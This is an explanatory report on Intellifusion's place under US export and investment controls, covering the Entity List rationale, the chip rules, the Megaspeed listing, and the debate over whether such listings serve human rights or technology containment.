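The Entity List does not bar Americans from investing in Intellifusion, but since 2 January 2025 a US Treasury rule on outbound investment has barred some investments in listed companies. The rule covers Chinese companies working in semiconductors, quantum technology and artificial intelligence. It prohibits certain investments and requires Americans to notify the Treasury of others. If the Chinese company is on the Entity List, an investment that would otherwise need only a notification is prohibited.

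US rules bar an American fund from buying new shares privately from Intellifusion unless an exception applies. The fund may be able to make the same investment in a Chinese designer of fairly simple chips that is not on the Entity List, provided it notifies the Treasury. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the deal or $377,700, whichever is greater, and a wilful violation can lead to prison.

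The main exception is for publicly traded securities. Americans may buy Intellifusion's Hong Kong shares once trading begins, but Intellifusion warns that Americans may be unable to take part in the offering itself. EqualOcean reported that the American venture firm Walden International helped lead the company's April 2020 funding round. A comparable private deal today would very probably be unlawful for an American investor.

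Intellifusion has lost some American investors, which narrows its choice of backers, but it has raised money elsewhere and is not currently short of funds. Its financing activities brought in 3.55 billion yuan in 2023, the year it went public in Shanghai, and it held 1.5 billion yuan in cash at the end of 2025.

The April 2026 filing is the latest known step towards a Hong Kong listing. The share price and offering size are blacked out, as is usual in a draft. A Hong Kong application lapses after six months unless renewed, so Intellifusion would have had to renew this one by the end of October 2026.

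## How the listing fits into US export controls on AI

### The first Xinjiang listings

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Intellifusion, it reused a charge and licence terms that it had written eight months earlier, in October 2019, when it added 28 Chinese entities to the Entity List over Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies: the regional Public Security Bureau, 18 city and county bureaus under it, and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, the voice-recognition company iFlytek, and the forensic data analysis company Xiamen Meiya Pico.

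BIS held that the police were "engaging in" abuses and that the companies were "enabling" those abuses, the same distinction it made in May 2020. The main difference between the two charges is that BIS added forced labour in 2020, when it also listed a yarn maker.

The law firm Baker McKenzie thought 2019 was probably the first time BIS had used the list against companies accused of human rights violations that did not otherwise involve items subject to the EAR. In a more traditional case, a company buys American electronics for a missile programme and BIS cuts off its supply. Under the 2019 approach, BIS can list a company because of what its own products do, even if they contain nothing American, so it did not have to allege that a DeepEye system contained a US part.

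Listing the suppliers also made it harder for the police to get American chips indirectly. If BIS had listed only the police, an American chip could still have reached them inside a Chinese camera. Because the camera maker is listed too, exporting the chip to it requires a licence.

### The military group of May 2020

On the day Intellifusion's listing took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 24 other entities on military grounds. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) gives more specific reasons for these listings than for the Xinjiang group. Ten of the entities had ties to the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops and tests China's nuclear weapons and has been on the list since 1997. BIS wrote that another, Harbin Institute of Technology, had sought to use US technology for missile programmes. It listed six more, including entries for the technology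 companies Qihoo 360 and CloudMinds, only because they posed a significant risk of becoming involved in military procurement.

Intellifusion and the rest of the Xinjiang group faced slightly milder terms than the military group. BIS applied a presumption of denial to license applications for every item bound for the military group, but reviewed certain safety goods case by case for the Xinjiang group. BIS said it wanted to review shipments to the military group in advance to prevent violations of its export rules, and shipments to the Xinjiang group to keep American goods out of the abuses.

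The department nevertheless announced all 33 additions together. Less than a month earlier, it had issued new export rules on commercial companies that work with military agencies, as the legal news site JD Supra (2020) noted. The Chinese government could easily have seen the two groups as parts of one policy.

Some of the companies added to the Entity List with Intellifusion later faced further restrictions. In December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from trading the shares of eight Chinese technology companies that it accused of supporting the surveillance of ethnic and religious minorities. The eight included CloudWalk and NetPosa, but not Intellifusion. Americans could therefore lawfully buy Intellifusion's shares when they began trading in Shanghai in 2023, but not CloudWalk's.

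In December 2021, the Treasury left Intellifusion off its list but named CloudWalk and Megvii, which were also still private companies. The omission may mean that US officials had less evidence on Intellifusion, though the Treasury never claimed that its list was complete.

### Controlling a user and controlling a technology

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced computing chips to China, regardless of the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) added certain chips, and computers containing them, to its control list. It also required licences for items going to supercomputer and semiconductor work in China, and extended its rules to more foreign-made products.

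The Entity List controls a user because of its conduct, while the chip rules control a technology because of its power. Four sales show the difference:

| Sale | Licence needed because of the buyer? | Licence needed because of the technology? |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary office laptop to an unlisted company in Shenzhen | No | No |
| The same laptop to Intellifusion | Yes | No |
| An advanced AI chip to an unlisted company in Shenzhen | No | Yes |
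| The same chip to Intellifusion | Yes | Yes |

Officials who control a user must judge a particular company, which can in principle get off the list by changing its conduct, or try to evade the controls through a front company. Officials who control a technology mainly need to know how powerful a chip is and where it is going. A front company in Shenzhen then gains nothing, because the destination is still China. A buyer in a third country is harder to control, since it may be able to obtain the chips lawfully and then pass them on.

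Intellifusion has been subject to both the Entity List and the chip controls since October 2022, when it also received its Footnote 4 designation. If the End-User Review Committee removed it from the Entity List, the company could buy ordinary American goods on the same terms as unlisted Chinese companies, but it would still need a licence for the most powerful chips. Conversely, looser chip rules would leave the Entity List restrictions in place. In 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced case-by-case review of licence applications for certain advanced computing chips, but Intellifusion's entry on the list carries a separate presumption of denial.

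BIS still cited human rights abuses to justify the chip rules, along with military modernisation, including weapons of mass destruction. But it now treated repression as one possible use of powerful computers in general, and did not have to connect a particular buyer with it.

Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, gave the same two reasons in December 2022, when the bureau listed 36 entities, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies. Most were listed for acquiring or trying to acquire American goods for China's military modernisation, according to *Export Restrictions Imposed on 36 Entities*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

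### Computing power and chip diversion

By 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security was also listing organisations for the AI models and supercomputers they built. In March it added 80 entities, none of them on human rights grounds. Its *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) lists 12 of them for developing advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for customers with close ties to China's military industry. The grounds for the other 68 included hypersonic weapons, quantum technology, nuclear and missile work, drones, the training of Chinese military pilots, and sales to listed companies such as Huawei.

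In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons for listing twelve AI and computing organisations. It said that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (a research institute) and one other organisation had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. Six more were subsidiaries of the server and cloud company Inspur, which BIS accused of helping to develop supercomputers for military use. It listed the remaining four over exascale supercomputers, which can perform at least a billion billion calculations per second. BIS gave all twelve a Footnote 4 designation and applied a flat policy of denial to ten, which is stricter than Intellifusion's terms.

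BIS then almost stopped adding entities to the list. In *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Koren and Spicher (2026) found that BIS had added entities every 35 days on average between 2018 and 2024. It added none from October 2025 to 26 June 2026, which they connected with the trade truce between the US and China. A Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post, *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist amid Nvidia investigation*, reported that the administration had held off listing the AI company DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 others to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, although US officials had flagged them all as national security risks.

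BIS ended the pause on 23 November 2026 by adding seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The best known is Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven were or would become involved in diverting advanced computing goods to unauthorised users or uses. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) pointed out that BIS did not say any diversion had taken place. Megaspeed had earlier denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Alibaba, which reportedly owns another of the seven, said its subsidiary had never diverted restricted chips.

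| | Intellifusion, 2020 | Megaspeed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated ground | "Implicated in" human rights abuses in Xinjiang | Significant risk of involvement in diverting advanced chips |
| Feared harm | Use of the company's products against Uyghurs and other minorities | Transfer of American technology to unauthorised users |
| Items that need a licence | All items subject to the EAR | All items subject to the EAR |
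| Licence policy | Presumption of denial, except for certain safety goods | Presumption of denial |

BIS applied the same legal test to both companies, but it made a more modest claim about Megaspeed than about Intellifusion and published more to support it. Six days before the filing, the Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation in a joint statement, which Bot Mutiny summarised. Commerce had opened the case in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US agents inspected a site with Singaporean police. These details don't prove that Megaspeed diverted chips, but they show what kind of conduct the government was investigating, and BIS published nothing comparable about Intellifusion.

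The restriction also suits the Megaspeed case better. The feared harm there is that the company will pass on advanced chips, and a licence requirement addresses this directly by limiting its access to them. With Intellifusion, the feared harm comes from the systems it sells. Because the Entity List restricts its purchases, the listing would reduce surveillance only if the company could not make or run those systems without American supplies.

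BIS still used human rights grounds in December 2024 to list the camera maker Uniview. The Megaspeed group was the first addition of 2026, so no listing that year had rested on human rights by late November. The March 2025 list alone does not show whether any listing in 2025 rested on human rights, because BIS made further additions in September, through *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), and in October. BIS still has the power to list entities on human rights grounds.

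### What such listings are for

Wilbur Ross presented the Xinjiang listings as a human rights measure. In October 2019 he said they would ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations", as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*. Much about the two groups of listings supports him. County police bureaus, a police college and a yarn maker would be odd targets in a contest over technology. BIS also made allowances for safety goods, which it did not do for the military group. On this view, a listing can succeed even if the surveillance continues, because its purpose is to end American complicity.

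The breadth of the restriction fits its human rights purpose less well. BIS presumes it will deny export licenses for nearly everything Intellifusion might buy, including goods with no plausible use in surveillance. The US also put another interest ahead of human rights when it removed the forensic institute from the Entity List as part of the fentanyl deal.

Beijing regards the listings as an abuse of export controls and a means of holding back Chinese technology. It can point out that the 2019 group included several of China's best-known AI companies and that BIS also listed Huawei affiliates and supercomputer developers that year. Its best evidence dates from after Intellifusion's listing. The American law firm Covington wrote in *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions* (2022) that the October 2022 rules reflected the Biden administration's "new approach to technology containment".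 Intellifusion received its Footnote 4 designation as part of that package.

Human rights concerns explain the May 2020 group better than containment does, since a government that mainly wanted to slow Chinese AI would have had little reason to list a yarn maker and a forensic laboratory. The US government has also pursued containment inconsistently, sparing DeepSeek and CXMT for the sake of the truce. Human rights concerns fit Intellifusion's entry as BIS wrote it in 2020, but containment, Beijing's explanation, fits the restrictions that BIS added in 2022 much better. The US government may well have had both motives throughout.

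Other critics doubt that the listings achieve much, whatever their purpose. The best argument that the list is too narrow comes from Millward and Peterson's count of suppliers to Xinjiang's security industry, which includes a great many unlisted companies that the authorities could turn to.

A listing can also leave out a company's subsidiaries. BIS listed Inspur Group in 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units* reported that chip companies were unsure in the meantime whether they had to stop supplying Inspur's subsidiaries. Reuters could not determine whether American companies had continued to supply them. The Affiliates Rule would have dealt with this problem, but BIS suspended it within weeks. Koren and Spicher cited an estimate that the rule covered 20,000 additional companies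 in China alone.

Koren and Spicher also argue that a list loses value when it stops growing, because buyers keep moving to new intermediaries. Their example is Tenco Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons. The company changed its name in 2022 and again in 2024, and BIS had to amend the entry each time. This argument applies better to smuggling networks than to Intellifusion, which has a stock-exchange listing, a known address and a brand to protect.

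Enforcement is harder to judge. Koren and Spicher count seven US export enforcement actions in 2026 up to late June, six of which arose from Entity List violations. BIS does enforce the list, but six cases in nearly six months is few for such a large set of restrictions. C4ADS found American chips in a 2024 contract for a Xinjiang school, which suggests that US technology was still reaching the region four years after Intellifusion's listing.

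Critics also argue that American restrictions push Chinese companies to replace American technology sooner. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the chip controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese competitors. Huang has an interest in the argument because Nvidia loses sales from the controls, but it is plausible. A company that may lose its American supplier at any time has a strong reason to find a Chinese one. Intellifusion's move to Chinese production fits this account.

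One company's history cannot show that the listing caused the change. China was promoting domestic chips long before 2019, and the 2022 controls gave unlisted companies the same incentive. A good test would compare the suppliers, research spending and sales of listed companies with those of similar unlisted ones, before and after the listing. The comparison could still be misleading if the committee chooses prominent companies, since they may have been growing faster than others anyway. Suppliers may also avoid unlisted Chinese customers, which would make the effect of a listing look smaller than it is.

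Listed companies may also lose money for reasons unrelated to American parts. In October 2019, Breen reported in *US blacklist casts pall over Chinese AI firms planning IPOs* that being on the Entity List would make Megvii's planned billion-dollar share sale in Hong Kong a challenge. Such losses could discourage other companies from taking police contracts in Xinjiang even if the listed companies replaced every American component. But companies can respond to that pressure only if they know which contracts to avoid, and BIS did not tell competitors what Intellifusion had done.
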